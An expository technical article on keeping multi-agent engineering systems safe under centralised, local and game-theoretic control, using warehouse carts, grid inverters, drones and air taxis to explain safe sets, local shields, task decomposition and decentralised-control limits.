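# Safety when control is divided among several agents: centralised, local and game-theoretic coordination

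## Controllers, safe states and three ways of dividing control

In engineering, control means choosing actions that steer a system, such as how hard to brake, how much power to feed into a line, or which cart moves next. Some systems are too large or spread out for one device to make all these choices easily. For example, warehouses run fleets of vehicles over a shared floor, and electricity networks contain large numbers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The engineer can give all the choices to one controller, split them among several local controllers, or treat the controllers as players in a game, each with its own score. This decision affects what can go wrong and how far a fault spreads.

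A controller is a rule that turns observations into actions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a mapping from the state of the system to an input that the hardware can deliver. The state is the list of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how the system will evolve. In the paper's example of two aircraft flying in formation at the same altitude, the state has eight quantities: two coordinates of position and two of velocity for each aircraft. Sensors often measure only part of the state, so the controller must act on incomplete information. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, a controller is usually called a "policy".

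When several controllers act at once, the system responds to the combination of their actions, called the joint action. For example, two warehouse carts, A and B, stand at the edge of a crossing that holds one cart, and each must Go or Wait. With A's action written first, the four joint actions are (Go, Go), (Go, Wait), (Wait, Go) and (Wait, Wait). Only (Go, Go) ends in a collision. Neither cart's action is dangerous by itself, so checking each cart separately may not ensure that the pair is safe.

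The crossing is a small case of multi-agent pathfinding, the standard abstract model of warehouse traffic. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (Nagai and Okumura, 2026) starts from the classical version, in which every vehicle either waits or moves to a neighbouring point at each tick of a shared clock. Two vehicles conflict if they occupy the same point or swap places.

### Safe states

A system can be unharmed now but unable to avoid harm later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but to stop in time it would have to brake at roughly 170 times the acceleration of gravity. It therefore helps to distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which nothing bad is happening at that moment. The safe set is usually smaller and contains the states from which some choice of actions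 keeps the system out of harm permanently.

Suppose a vehicle is heading straight at a wall and can brake at no more than one unit of deceleration. From speed *v* it needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop, so at distance *d* from the wall it is safe exactly when *d* ≥ *v*²/2. At speed 4 it needs 8 units of distance, and at speed 5 it needs 12.5. A state with *d* between zero and *v*²/2 passes a collision check but still leads to a collision. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, accounts for such states when robots move among walls and moving obstacles. The safety value of a state there is a directly computed quantity, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, minus a correction for the robot's dynamics that is never negative.

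Warehouse carts have this problem too. In the more realistic model of Nagai and Okumura, a cart's speed, measured in cells per tick, can change by only one at each tick. A cart at speed 3 therefore rolls through three cells, then two, then one before it stops, for a total of six. If two carts at speed 2 are each two cells short of the crossing, both must advance two cells on the next tick. They will collide whatever their controllers choose, even though the floor between them is still clear.

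In the running example, both carts stand still, so Wait is always available and the starting state is safe. The safe joint actions, meaning those that keep the system inside the safe set, are (Go, Wait), (Wait, Go) and (Wait, Wait). If A had been rolling too fast to stop, only (Go, Wait) would be safe.

A safe set is useful because it is invariant, meaning that a state inside it stays inside. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes two versions of invariance. A set is controlled invariant if some controller can keep the state inside it, and forward invariant if the controller in use does keep it inside. The safe set as defined above is the largest controlled invariant part of the constraint set. Hobbs and colleagues call that part the viability kernel, and they use "safe set" more loosely, for any region within the constraints that a given controller holds invariant.

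The distinction matters more when several controllers share control of a system. The existence of a safe course of action doesn't guarantee that the installed controllers will take it. Forward invariance is a property of a system together with its controller, and here "the controller" means all the local rules taken together. Changing the rule in cart B can therefore void a guarantee that held for the pair, even if cart A is unchanged.

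Engineers can check invariance without following every possible trajectory. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the basic test to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. The test uses a smooth function *h* of the state that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. Under mild conditions, the set is invariant exactly when *h* is not decreasing at any point on the edge. If engineers cannot find such a function, they can use a known fallback manoeuvre instead. For example, they can simulate full braking from the current state and accept that state if the simulated path avoids harm and ends at rest somewhere safe. This method recognises only the states from which that manoeuvre works, so it may reject others from which a better manoeuvre would avoid harm.

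### What safety leaves out

Safety in this sense requires only that bad things do not happen, while liveness requires that good things eventually do. Ames and colleagues take this idea of safety from Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. Two carts that both Wait forever are safe but deliver nothing, so task success is a separate requirement. A designer can always gain safety by giving up some task success.

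Control theory has traditionally focused more on stability than on safety. Roughly, a system is asymptotically stable at a target if, when it starts near the target, it stays near and eventually settles there. This is a kind of liveness and concerns the destination more than the route, so a controller may reliably bring a cart to its parking bay along a path that clips a shelf. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that an asymptotically stable set is necessarily forward invariant, so proving that a hazard-free region is asymptotically stable also proves that a system starting inside it is safe. Safety does not imply stability, however, because a cart can wander about a safe area indefinitely without settling anywhere.

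Safety is also distinct from reliability, though people confuse the two. Hobbs and colleagues describe reliability as freedom from errors and failures, and safety as freedom from harm. If a cart's motor dies in an empty aisle, the cart has failed without causing harm. A cart that correctly executes Go at every crossing, even when the crossing is occupied, is reliable but dangerous. Security concerns harm that someone else intends.

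### Who decides, with what information, toward what end

The three ways of dividing control differ in who decides, what each decider knows and what each one optimises.

| Scheme | Who decides | What the decider knows | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised control | One controller sets every action | Measurements from the whole system | One objective for the whole system |
| Local control | Each local controller sets its own part | Its own measurements, with or without messages from others | A local objective, or its part of a shared one |
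| Game-theoretic coordination | Each player sets its own action | Varies from game to game | Its own payoff, which depends on the joint action |

*Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control* (Rafy, Patari and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from the electricity grid of the information available under each arrangement. Under centralised control, a supervisor receives the measurements, earlier commands, operating limits and status of every participating device. A device working alone has only its own measurements, commands and limits, plus whatever its controller has kept in memory. If neighbouring devices can communicate, each also receives compact messages from those it is electrically related to, such as how much spare capacity they have.

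Control engineers usually call local controllers "decentralised" if they do not communicate and "distributed" if they do. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (2026) follows this usage, as does *Partitioning techniques for non-centralized predictive control* (Riccardi, Laurenti and De Schutter, 2025), which adds "hierarchical" for systems with a coordinator above the local controllers. Usage varies, though. Rafy and colleagues describe a "zonal decentralised" mode in which a leader collects data from a group of devices and sends commands back, which is centralised control within the zone.

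Controllers that exchange no messages still affect one another through the physical system. The usual remedy, according to Riccardi and colleagues, is to assume that the neighbours' influence stays inside an invariant set. Each local controller then plans for any influence within that set. The plan depends on this assumption, so it is no longer justified if a neighbour's influence leaves the set.

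The same hardware can serve quite different objectives. *Dynamic collision avoidance for multiple robotic manipulators* (2021) describes three ways to plan the motion of several robot arms. A single optimisation can plan for every arm at once against a common cost. Alternatively, each arm can be a separate agent that negotiates with the others until they agree on the motions that are best for a shared cost. Or each agent can reduce its own cost, while its motion still constrains what the others can do.

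At the crossing, a centralised controller tracks both carts and issues one joint action, such as (Go, Wait), then (Wait, Go) once A is clear. It doesn't need to predict what either cart will do because it chooses both actions. Local controllers without communication need a rule fixed in advance: the cart on the main aisle has right of way, and the cart on the side aisle Waits whenever its sensor detects another cart at the crossing. If the carts can exchange messages, they can instead compare arrival times and let the earlier one Go, breaking ties by serial number. Under game-theoretic coordination, each cart has a payoff for each of the four joint actions and chooses its own action based on what it predicts the other will do.

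### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

*Game theory, learning, and control systems* (Shamma, 2019) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a function for each player that assigns a number to every joint action. This number is the player's payoff, which Shamma calls utility, and higher payoffs are better. Engineers often work with costs, which are payoffs with the sign reversed.

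A player's best response is an action that gives it the highest payoff available, taking the other players' actions as fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action in which every player is already making a best response, so that none can gain by changing only its own action. For two players with payoff functions *u*₁ and *u*₂, the joint action (*a*₁, *a*₂) is a Nash equilibrium if

*u*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂) ≥ *u*₁(*b*₁, *a*₂) for every alternative *b*₁, and

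*u*₂(*a*₁, *a*₂) ≥ *u*₂(*a*₁, *b*₂) for every alternative *b*₂.

These conditions do not include the safe set, so whether an equilibrium at the crossing is also a safe joint action depends on the carts' payoffs.

In control, game theory covers cooperation as well as rivalry. Marden and Shamma (2018), in *Game Theory and Control*, note that a controller can be seen as a decision maker, and they survey three uses of game theory. In the first, a controller plays against a hostile environment that gains what the controller loses. In the second, several controllers form a team with a common goal but different information. In the third, a designer creates a game and rules for adapting to it so that interacting subsystems achieve a collective objective.

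That last use shows why game-theoretic coordination overlaps with local control. A game describes how deciders interact but doesn't specify where the computing happens. Shamma distinguishes between using such a model descriptively and prescriptively. An analyst uses it descriptively to model commuters whose journey times depend on one another's routes. A designer uses it prescriptively to give each device in a group of mobile sensors an artificial payoff and a learning rule, chosen so that the group covers an area well. Each sensor is then both a local controller and a player. In *Distributed control and game design*, Paccagnan (2018) studies how to choose payoffs so that every equilibrium recovers a large share of the best achievable welfare. Welfare there means a global objective, so safety has to be part of that objective or be ensured separately.

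A change of scheme can also change what counts as a violation. Standard pathfinding forbids conflicts and typically assumes central control and synchronised movement. *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (Hanaka, Melissinos and Ono, 2026) models vehicles that move without a shared clock. Each vehicle chooses its own route and incurs a penalty for every other vehicle whose route uses the same stretch in the opposite direction. In an illustration with four vehicles, one vehicle's route meets the others head-on four times, for a penalty of 4. Penalising head-on encounters instead of forbidding them is reasonable if an encounter means a delay, but much less so if it means a crash.

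Real systems mix the schemes. Human drivers, whom an engineer can model but cannot program, may share roads with autonomous vehicles. In coalitional control, which Riccardi and colleagues also review, local controllers play a cooperative game to lower the operating cost of the whole network. The grid controllers of Rafy and colleagues switch schemes while running. A device switches to working alone if its own readings look anomalous. If reports from neighbours point to a wider disturbance and the devices are strongly coupled, it joins a temporary zone with a leader. If feasibility or resources become the concern, it hands control to the central supervisor. Changing scheme can disturb the voltage, so the design imposes a minimum time in each mode and limits how fast a device's commands may change.

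## When a task can be split without losing safety

A task is easier to split safely when its safety requirements can be checked one robot at a time. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates these requirements from those that belong to the whole team. An engineer can check whether a cart keeps to its speed limit, or stays far enough from a shelf, by looking at that cart alone, and if every cart meets the requirement, so does the fleet. Collisions between carts are different, because whether cart A may enter a crossing depends on what cart B does. Connectivity, the requirement that messages can travel between any two robots, directly or through others, may depend on the positions of all the robots.

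### The product condition

A local permission set contains the actions that one controller may take without checking what the others choose at that moment. Suppose *n* controllers have the permission sets *P*₁ to *P*ₙ. Nothing links their choices, so any combination of permitted actions can occur. Mathematicians call the set of all these combinations a product and write it *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ. The split is therefore safe in a state *x* exactly when every combination is a safe joint action:

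*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ ⊆ Safe(*x*),

where Safe(*x*) is the set of safe joint actions in that state. Each permission set must also contain at least one action, since otherwise its controller has nothing it may do.

At the crossing, Safe(*x*) contains (Go, Wait), (Wait, Go) and (Wait, Wait). Four ways of setting the permissions show what the condition allows.

| A may choose | B may choose | Joint actions that can occur | Result |
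|---|---|---|---|
| Go or Wait | Go or Wait | All four | Unsafe, because (Go, Go) can occur |
| Wait | Wait | (Wait, Wait) | Safe, but neither cart crosses |
| Go or Wait | Wait | (Go, Wait), (Wait, Wait) | Safe, and A can cross |
| Wait | Go or Wait | (Wait, Go), (Wait, Wait) | Safe, and B can cross |

A cautious designer might permit an action only if it is safe whatever the other cart does. Go fails that test for both carts, so each may only Wait, and neither ever crosses. The products {Go, Wait} × {Wait} and {Wait} × {Go, Wait} avoid this deadlock, but each needs a prior agreement about who yields. Without that agreement, A's controller might follow the rule that lets A cross while B's follows the rule that lets B cross, which allows (Go, Go) even though each rule is safe when both carts follow it.

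*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an equivalent example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent may choose only what is safe whatever the other chooses, both must choose 0. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can also choose 1. A set of such promises is a contract.

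No safe product of permission sets can keep all the safe joint actions at the crossing, and the loss grows with the number of carts. With *n* carts around one cell, there are *n* + 1 safe joint actions, those in which at most one cart goes. Two carts that both had Go in their permission sets could go at the same time, so a safe product can include Go for only one cart, which leaves at most two joint actions. With ten carts, a centralised controller can choose among eleven safe joint actions, while local controllers under any fixed agreement can reach at most two. The agreement can change over time so that every cart gets a turn. With two carts, a traffic light switches between {Go, Wait} × {Wait} and {Wait} × {Go, Wait}, with a pause for the crossing to clear.

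Any single safe joint action is a product of permission sets that each contain one action. So a safe split exists wherever a centralised controller could keep the system safe, provided that every controller knows the full state and all of them have agreed in advance on the same rule for picking a safe joint action. Each controller then computes the centralised decision and carries out its own part.

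Local controllers often lack that information. If a controller cannot tell two states apart, it must use the same permission set in both. Suppose B's sensor cannot detect whether A is at the crossing. If A may Go whenever it is there, B may never Go, even when the crossing is empty. *P*₁ to *P*ₙ must satisfy the product condition in every state, while each depends only on what its own controller can observe. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes earlier work that uses a SAT solver to decide whether suitable local sets exist. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical constraints.

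Where a task can be split safely, the condition for splitting it works in practice. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use it to divide a central shield, a runtime filter that blocks unsafe actions, into local shields that need no communication. With such local shields, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in a gridworld during training or evaluation, compared with thousands during training without a shield.

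In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) prove that if each local shield keeps its own agent safe, the shields combine into a safe shield for the whole system. They add that the theorem is often of little practical use because such local shields may not exist. Adalat and colleagues found this problem in three of their six test environments, where no set of local permissions was safe against everything the other agents might do.

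One of the three is a simulated warehouse where an unloaded robot in a queue must not keep blocking a robot that carries a requested shelf. The blocker cannot safely Wait, as each cart could at the crossing, because waiting breaks this rule. Whether it can get out of the way can depend on what the carrier does in the same step. When it does, the blocker has no action that is safe whatever the carrier does, and its permission set can become empty.

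In another of the three, a runner passes through doors that stay open only while other agents stand on pressure plates. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a route back until it reaches the goal. An agent might step off its plate, so permissions that don't rely on the other agents' behaviour never let the runner enter a doorway. If the agents on the plates promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can go through.

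### When every local specification holds but the system fails

The product condition concerns permitted actions at one moment. A similar gap can arise when a designer writes a separate specification for what each agent's behaviour should achieve over the whole task. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) start from an intended specification for the whole system, which the designer approximates with local specifications, for example by choosing each agent's rewards and observations. On their account, emergent failure occurs when the system satisfies all the local specifications but not the intended global one.

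Splitting a task among agents can introduce two errors. First, a designer may divide the global specification into local ones that only approximate it. Second, a programmer or learning algorithm may produce controllers that only roughly satisfy those local specifications. Better training can reduce the second error but not the first, so controllers that perfectly satisfy their local specifications can still jointly violate the global one.

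Altmann and colleagues tested the idea in two gridworlds with two agents each. Agents lost 1 point for every step and gained 50 for every target. Some agents planned their routes greedily, and others used reinforcement learning, with their own position and that of the nearest target as input. The learning agents trained separately and met only at evaluation, as might happen when a factory buys robots from different vendors. The planning agents also chose their routes without considering each other.

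In one gridworld, the agents had to collect a set of coins in as few steps as possible. The left agent started equally far from two coins, one of which was closer to the other agent. If the left agent headed for that coin, it arrived too late. It was then late to the next coin too, and followed the other agent around without collecting anything. In the example with five coins, this took 20 steps. Both kinds of agent behaved like this in 15 of 20 random arrangements of between 2 and 12 coins.

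The other gridworld had two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. Each agent's target was in the opposite room, and both agents started at the same distance from the door. Each took its shortest path, which was the right choice for an agent on its own, and they met in the doorway. Neither could pass, so they stayed there until the run ended at 30 steps, and neither reached its target.

The researchers then changed the local specifications without adding a central controller. For the coins, they made the cost of a planning agent's step depend on its row, and they made a learning agent count a coin as further away if another agent stood on its path. The agents then divided the coins between them, which saved at least four steps on average. For the doorway, they gave one learning agent an extra target to visit first, and changed the planning agents' costs so that the best routes had different lengths.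 The learning agents then needed 13 steps on average and the planning agents 16.8. Training for the doorway task converged for only six of the ten random seeds.

Both repairs break a tie. The detour before the doorway makes one agent arrive later, as if the agents had agreed that it would yield. The designers built that agreement into the costs and targets, so the agents never had to communicate. They knew where it was needed because they had already seen the system fail in that layout.

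These failures were wasted effort and deadlock, with no danger of collision, so the system lost liveness but stayed safe in the narrow sense. Altmann and colleagues use a broader idea of safety, taken from an industry standard, that covers hazards caused by inadequate system functions. They also acknowledge that their environments are simple and that designers may not know the intended global specification accurately. The experiments show the mechanism clearly but give little indication of how often it causes harm in real systems.

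### Splitting a sequence of events

Many tasks specify an order of events, such as "A clears the crossing, then B enters". Karimadini and Lin (2009), in *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, work out exactly when two agents can divide such a task. They describe the task as an automaton, a diagram in which each arrow is an event that leads from one state to another. The diagram allows only certain sequences of events.

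Each of the two agents has a set of events. Events in both sets are shared, and the rest are private. An agent's local task is the original diagram with every event outside that agent's set erased. When the local tasks are recombined, one agent's private events can occur in any order relative to the other's, but a shared event can happen only when both agents are ready for it. The split succeeds if the recombined tasks behave exactly like the original.

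The crossing shows how a split can fail. Let *a* be the event that A clears the crossing and *b* the event that B enters it. The task allows *a* followed by *b*. If both events are private, A's local task is to do *a* at some point and B's is to do *b* at some point. Neither local task fixes the order, so the recombined tasks also allow *b* before *a*. In that case B enters while A is still there, even though each cart carries out its own task correctly.

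Adding a shared event makes the split safe. Let *c* be a signal that both carts take part in, and let the task be *a*, then *c*, then *b*. A's local task is now "clear the crossing, then signal", and B's is "wait for the signal, then enter". A ensures that *a* comes before *c*, and B ensures that *c* comes before *b*, so the only possible complete sequence is the intended one.

Choices between agents need a shared signal, just as orderings do. Suppose that either A or B may cross, but not both. If all events are private, A's local task permits A to cross and B's permits B to cross, so both can. Letting A choose fixes this. A either crosses or sends the shared signal, and B may cross only after the signal.

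Karimadini and Lin prove that four conditions are necessary and sufficient for two agents:

- If private events of different agents are both possible in some state, both orders must be allowed from there.
- If private events of different agents follow one another, swapping them must not change what can happen next.
- If two allowed sequences have the same first shared event, one agent's part of one sequence must fit with the other agent's part of the other.
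- If erasing events leaves an agent with two branches that begin with the same event, both branches must allow the same continuations. Otherwise the agent may take a branch on which it gets stuck.

The third condition is the least obvious. Suppose two carts, A and B, need to pass each other using a north lane and a south lane, and they exchange one signal, "ready", before setting off. The task allows A north and B south, or A south and B north. After "ready", each cart's local task allows either lane, so both can pick the north lane, because the signal doesn't specify which plan to use. The split works if the carts share two different signals, one for each plan.

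Karimadini and Lin also prove that the recombined tasks can follow every sequence in the original task. Most of the conditions prevent extra sequences, which would be dangerous if the original excluded them for safety.

*Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems* (Karimadini and Lin, 2011) gives the corresponding conditions for any number of agents. If the task depends on which of two events occurs, or on their order, at least one agent must have both events in its set so that it can decide. The recombined local tasks must also not allow an illegal sequence or block a legal one. When these conditions hold and each local controller achieves its own task, the team achieves the global task. Sharing events requires communication, so designers want to share as few as possible, although a spare route for an event can help if a message fails.

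The result is exact, but it covers only the order of events, not how long a signal takes or how far a cart rolls while waiting for it. A designer must therefore make sure separately that the physical carts can follow the diagram.

### How long controllers can act alone

Two carts at opposite ends of a warehouse do not yet need to agree on how to cross paths. *Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety* (Kim, Arcak and colleagues, 2018) calculates how long controllers can safely go without coordinating.

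The construction begins with a joint controller that gives a set *C*(*x*) of acceptable joint actions in each state *x*. If the controllers can communicate, they agree on one member of this set. If they cannot, each might treat any of its own actions as acceptable if it appears in some member of *C*(*x*). The possible combinations are then the product of the individual lists, which always contains *C*(*x*) and may be larger. At the crossing, *C*(*x*) contains (Go, Wait), (Wait, Go) and (Wait, Wait), with cart A's action listed first. Each cart's list is therefore {Go, Wait}, and the product also contains (Go, Go).

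In Kim and colleagues' example, two vehicles face each other in the same lane, and each can stay or switch lanes. They avoid a collision only if exactly one switches. If they crash, the fault lies in their failure to negotiate rather than with either vehicle alone, since each action would have been safe with the right response from the other.

The calculation works backwards from *K*, the set of states from which the joint controller keeps the system safe forever if the controllers coordinate. The first step keeps only the states in *K* from which every combination of uncoordinated actions leads back into *K*. From any of these, the system can go one step without coordination and still be recoverable. The next repetition keeps only the states from which every such combination leads into this smaller set, which allows two steps without coordination. After *D* repetitions, the remaining states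 are those from which the controllers can act alone for *D* steps and then resume coordination safely.

Suppose the carts move at most one cell per tick and can stop at once, with A five moves from the crossing and B eight. They cannot both be in the crossing before the eighth tick, so any choices are safe for seven ticks. In general, the carts can act independently for one tick less than the number of moves the farther cart needs to reach the crossing. They can then check again, and if A has already left the crossing, they do not need to negotiate.

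This suggests a way to reduce communication. Each controller looks up the number of safe steps for the current state in a precomputed table and counts down from it. The controllers act independently until the countdown reaches zero, then agree on a joint action and start again. Kim and colleagues prove that a system that starts in *K* and follows this schedule stays safe. The proof assumes that each controller knows the full state when it sets the countdown, and that the controllers can connect and agree within a single step when it ends. If connecting takes longer, they must start connecting before the countdown ends.

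In one test, two agents controlled a point on a plane, one moving it horizontally and the other vertically, each at a speed of at most 1. The point had to stay inside a circle of radius 0.8. Starting from the centre, the computed limit on how long the agents could safely go without communicating was 29 steps of 0.01 seconds, or 0.29 seconds. The exact limit is 0.8/√2, about 0.565 seconds, because the point leaves the circle soonest when both agents move at full speed. The difference comes mainly from replacing continuous positions with a grid. The shorter limit is still safe, but it makes the agents communicate about twice as often as they need to.

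The researchers also applied the method to two vehicles approaching an intersection without signals. The longer the delay before the vehicles could connect, the larger the region that is unsafe without communication. Engineers can use this calculation to decide how fast a radio link must be, or how far from a crossing the vehicles must start communicating.

### Safe pairs in an unsafe group

Checking a group of vehicles pair by pair may miss a danger that involves three of them. Suppose three carts are rolling too fast to stop, and each must turn into a side bay on the next tick, but only two bays are free. Any two carts can take one bay each, so every pair has a safe joint action, but the three together do not. Even a perfect centralised controller could not keep all three safe, because the system had already left its safe set while every pairwise check was still passing.

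Control engineers use the term "leaky corner" for the states that lie inside every pairwise safe set but outside the safe set for the whole group. In these states, an agent can satisfy each constraint separately but not all of them at once.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) shows, using simulated air taxis, that three aircraft can come too close together even when each pair is safe on its own. The aircraft must fly at 60 knots or more to stay in the air and can turn only gradually, so they cannot stop and wait. For each pair, the researchers computed the relative positions, headings and speeds from which the two aircraft, working together, can stay the required distance apart indefinitely. A filter based on this safe set kept two aircraft far enough apart when they were near its edge. The researchers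 then added a third aircraft, so that one was flying at 110 knots towards two others, both about 1.3 kilometres ahead but on different sides of its path. All three pairs were inside their safe sets and all three aircraft tried to avoid each other, but they still came closer than the required distance.

The direct solution is to compute the safe set for all three aircraft together. Describing the relative state of just two air taxis takes five quantities, and the computation for that pair took up to an hour on a graphics processor. Each extra aircraft adds more quantities, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of quantities. Finding the leaky corners without redoing the whole analysis remains an open problem, according to Choi and colleagues.

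One condition avoids some of these conflicts. Every neighbour of an aircraft must be inside the pairwise safe set, and at most one may be close enough to cause a loss of separation by manoeuvring in the worst possible way. The aircraft can then cooperate with that neighbour, while the others can stay clear whatever the aircraft does. The condition doesn't guarantee that the neighbours' manoeuvres won't interfere with one another, so it doesn't prove that the whole group is safe.

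Choi and colleagues built this idea into a system with three layers. The first is a learned policy that chooses each agent's route. In training, the policy receives a penalty when more than one other agent is within a "conflict range" and approaching, so it learns to avoid crowded situations. The second layer identifies the neighbour that poses the most urgent danger. The third, a safety filter, changes the agent's action only as much as needed to keep the two agents safe. The filter uses a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative in the safe region, and limits how fast it can decrease.

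In simulations with four small drones, the number used in training, this layered system had no near-collisions, meaning moments when two drones were closer than the safety distance. Two rival methods, one that learned its barrier function from experience and one that used a standard formula, did about as well. With eight drones that started and finished in two parallel lines, the layered system still had no near-collisions and every drone reached its goal. But near-collisions made up 9.1% of the recorded data for the learned barrier and 8.8% for the standard formula.

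Three real drones also flew through two shared waypoints. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the layered training and in 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the safety filter. The filter was active in flight and protected the drones in both cases, but the policy trained with the filter conflicted with it less often. In the slower case, the filter kept one drone away from its first waypoint while others were passing, so that drone had to go round again.

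Coordinating air taxis was harder. The researchers simulated dense traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area, with eight routes merging into one corridor in one scenario and two corridors crossing in the other. They compared three kinds of training over 25 random runs per scenario. The two right-hand columns give percentages of the recorded data.

| Scenario | Training | Mean travel time | Near-collisions | Several neighbours in conflict range |
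|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, 8 aircraft | No filter or penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging, 8 aircraft | Filter only | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging, 8 aircraft | Filter and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing, 16 aircraft | No filter or penalty | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing, 16 aircraft | Filter only | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing, 16 aircraft | Filter and penalty | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

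The full method cut travel time by about a third in both scenarios, but its effect on safety varied. Near-collisions fell by more than half where the routes merged, but where the corridors crossed, their number was almost the same as with no safety measures in training. Training with the pairwise filter alone more than doubled near-collisions at the crossing. Adding the penalty for crowding brought the number back down, which suggests that keeping aircraft out of three-way conflicts mattered more than training them to resolve each pair. Near-collisions never reached zero in either scenario, and the method's formal guarantee covers only two aircraft at a time.

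## Centralised control: what it can guarantee and where it breaks

A controller that knows the full state and commands every vehicle can use every safe joint action, including those that safe local permissions have to exclude. At the crossing, for example, it can let whichever cart carries the more urgent order go first. It can also use moves that are safe only in combination, such as two carts in a narrow aisle reversing together. It can keep the system inside the safe set, provided it chooses correctly, its information is current and its commands arrive.

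### What shared information makes possible

A single controller can stabilise some systems that several separate controllers cannot. Suppose cart A has drifted off the centre line of its lane. Its distance *x* from the line doubles at every tick unless its motor applies a correction *u*, so the next value of *x* is 2*x* + *u*. A's position sensor has failed. A camera on cart B measures *x*, but B cannot steer A. A centralised controller reads the camera and sets *u* = −2*x*, which brings A back to the line in one tick. If the carts have separate controllers that cannot communicate, A's controller has no measurement of *x*, and a drift of 1 centimetre grows to more than 10 metres in ten ticks.

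Engineers call the doubling in this example a decentralised fixed mode. A mode is a pattern of motion in a linear system that grows or shrinks at its own rate. Wang and Davison defined fixed modes in 1973 as modes that local controllers cannot change when each controller only multiplies its own measurements by constants. *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures* (2017) states that local linear controllers, even ones with memory, can stabilise the system if and only if every fixed mode dies away by itself. *A Class of LTI Distributed Observers for LTI Plants* (2014) compares fixed modes to the parts of a centrally controlled system that no actuator can move or no sensor can detect. In the example, an actuator can move *x* and a sensor can detect it, but they belong to different controllers.

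The test covers only linear controllers whose rules stay the same over time. Nonlinear or time-varying controllers may remove some fixed modes, though not the one in the example, because B's actions don't affect A's sensor readings. When one controller's actions do affect what another measures, they can carry information.

Hans Witsenhausen published a famous example in 1968. A system starts with a random error *X*₀, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The first controller sees *X*₀ exactly and can shift it by any amount *U*₁, at a cost of *k*²*U*₁². The second controller sees the shifted error only through random noise *N* with standard deviation 1, and then subtracts an amount *U*₂ free of charge. In symbols,

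*X*₁ = *X*₀ + *U*₁, *Y* = *X*₁ + *N*, *X*₂ = *X*₁ − *U*₂,

where *Y* is what the second controller sees and *X*₂ is the error that remains. The aim is to minimise the average of *k*²*U*₁² + *X*₂².

A single controller with both sets of information would leave *X*₀ alone and then subtract it exactly, at a total cost of zero. With two controllers, one knows the error, but any change it makes adds to the cost. The other can change the error at no cost but cannot observe it precisely.

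When one controller faces a problem of this kind, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, a linear rule is always optimal. Witsenhausen showed that linear rules can be suboptimal when two controllers have different information. At the usual illustrative values, *σ* = 5 and *k* = 0.2, the best pair of linear rules has a total cost of 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive error to 5 and every negative one to −5, it uses the state of the system to send the second controller a message. The noise is almost never large enough to make 5 look like −5, so the second controller can remove nearly all of the error. The total cost falls to about 0.40, almost all of it from the first controller's shift.

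*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) establishes exactly when linear rules are optimal. If *σ* is at most ½, they are optimal for every positive *k*. For larger *σ*, they are optimal only when *k* reaches a threshold, which rises towards 2 as *σ* grows. At *σ* = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, far above *k* = 0.2. Below the threshold, no optimal rule for the first controller consists of finitely many polynomial pieces or belongs to a much broader class of well-behaved functions, though simple rules may still come close to the optimum. Because the cost is an average, the result concerns performance more than safety. But if the remaining error is a distance from a hazard, divided controllers need a safety margin that a fully informed controller doesn't.

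Dividing information also makes planning harder. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies systems whose state changes partly at random and partly in response to actions. The problem is to decide whether some plan earns at least a given average reward within a fixed number of steps.

| Who sees what | Complexity class | What it means for a planner |
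|---|---|---|
| Every decision uses the full state | P-complete | Solvable in polynomial time |
| One controller with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | Probably no polynomial-time method |
| Two or more controllers, each with its own partial observations | NEXP-complete | Certainly no polynomial-time method, and probably doubly exponential time in the worst case |

A local plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations the controller might receive. With two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 2,046 such sequences, and with two actions there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible plans for each controller. A single controller can summarise its past as a probability for each state, but a local controller must also allow for what the others may have seen and what they will do as a result.

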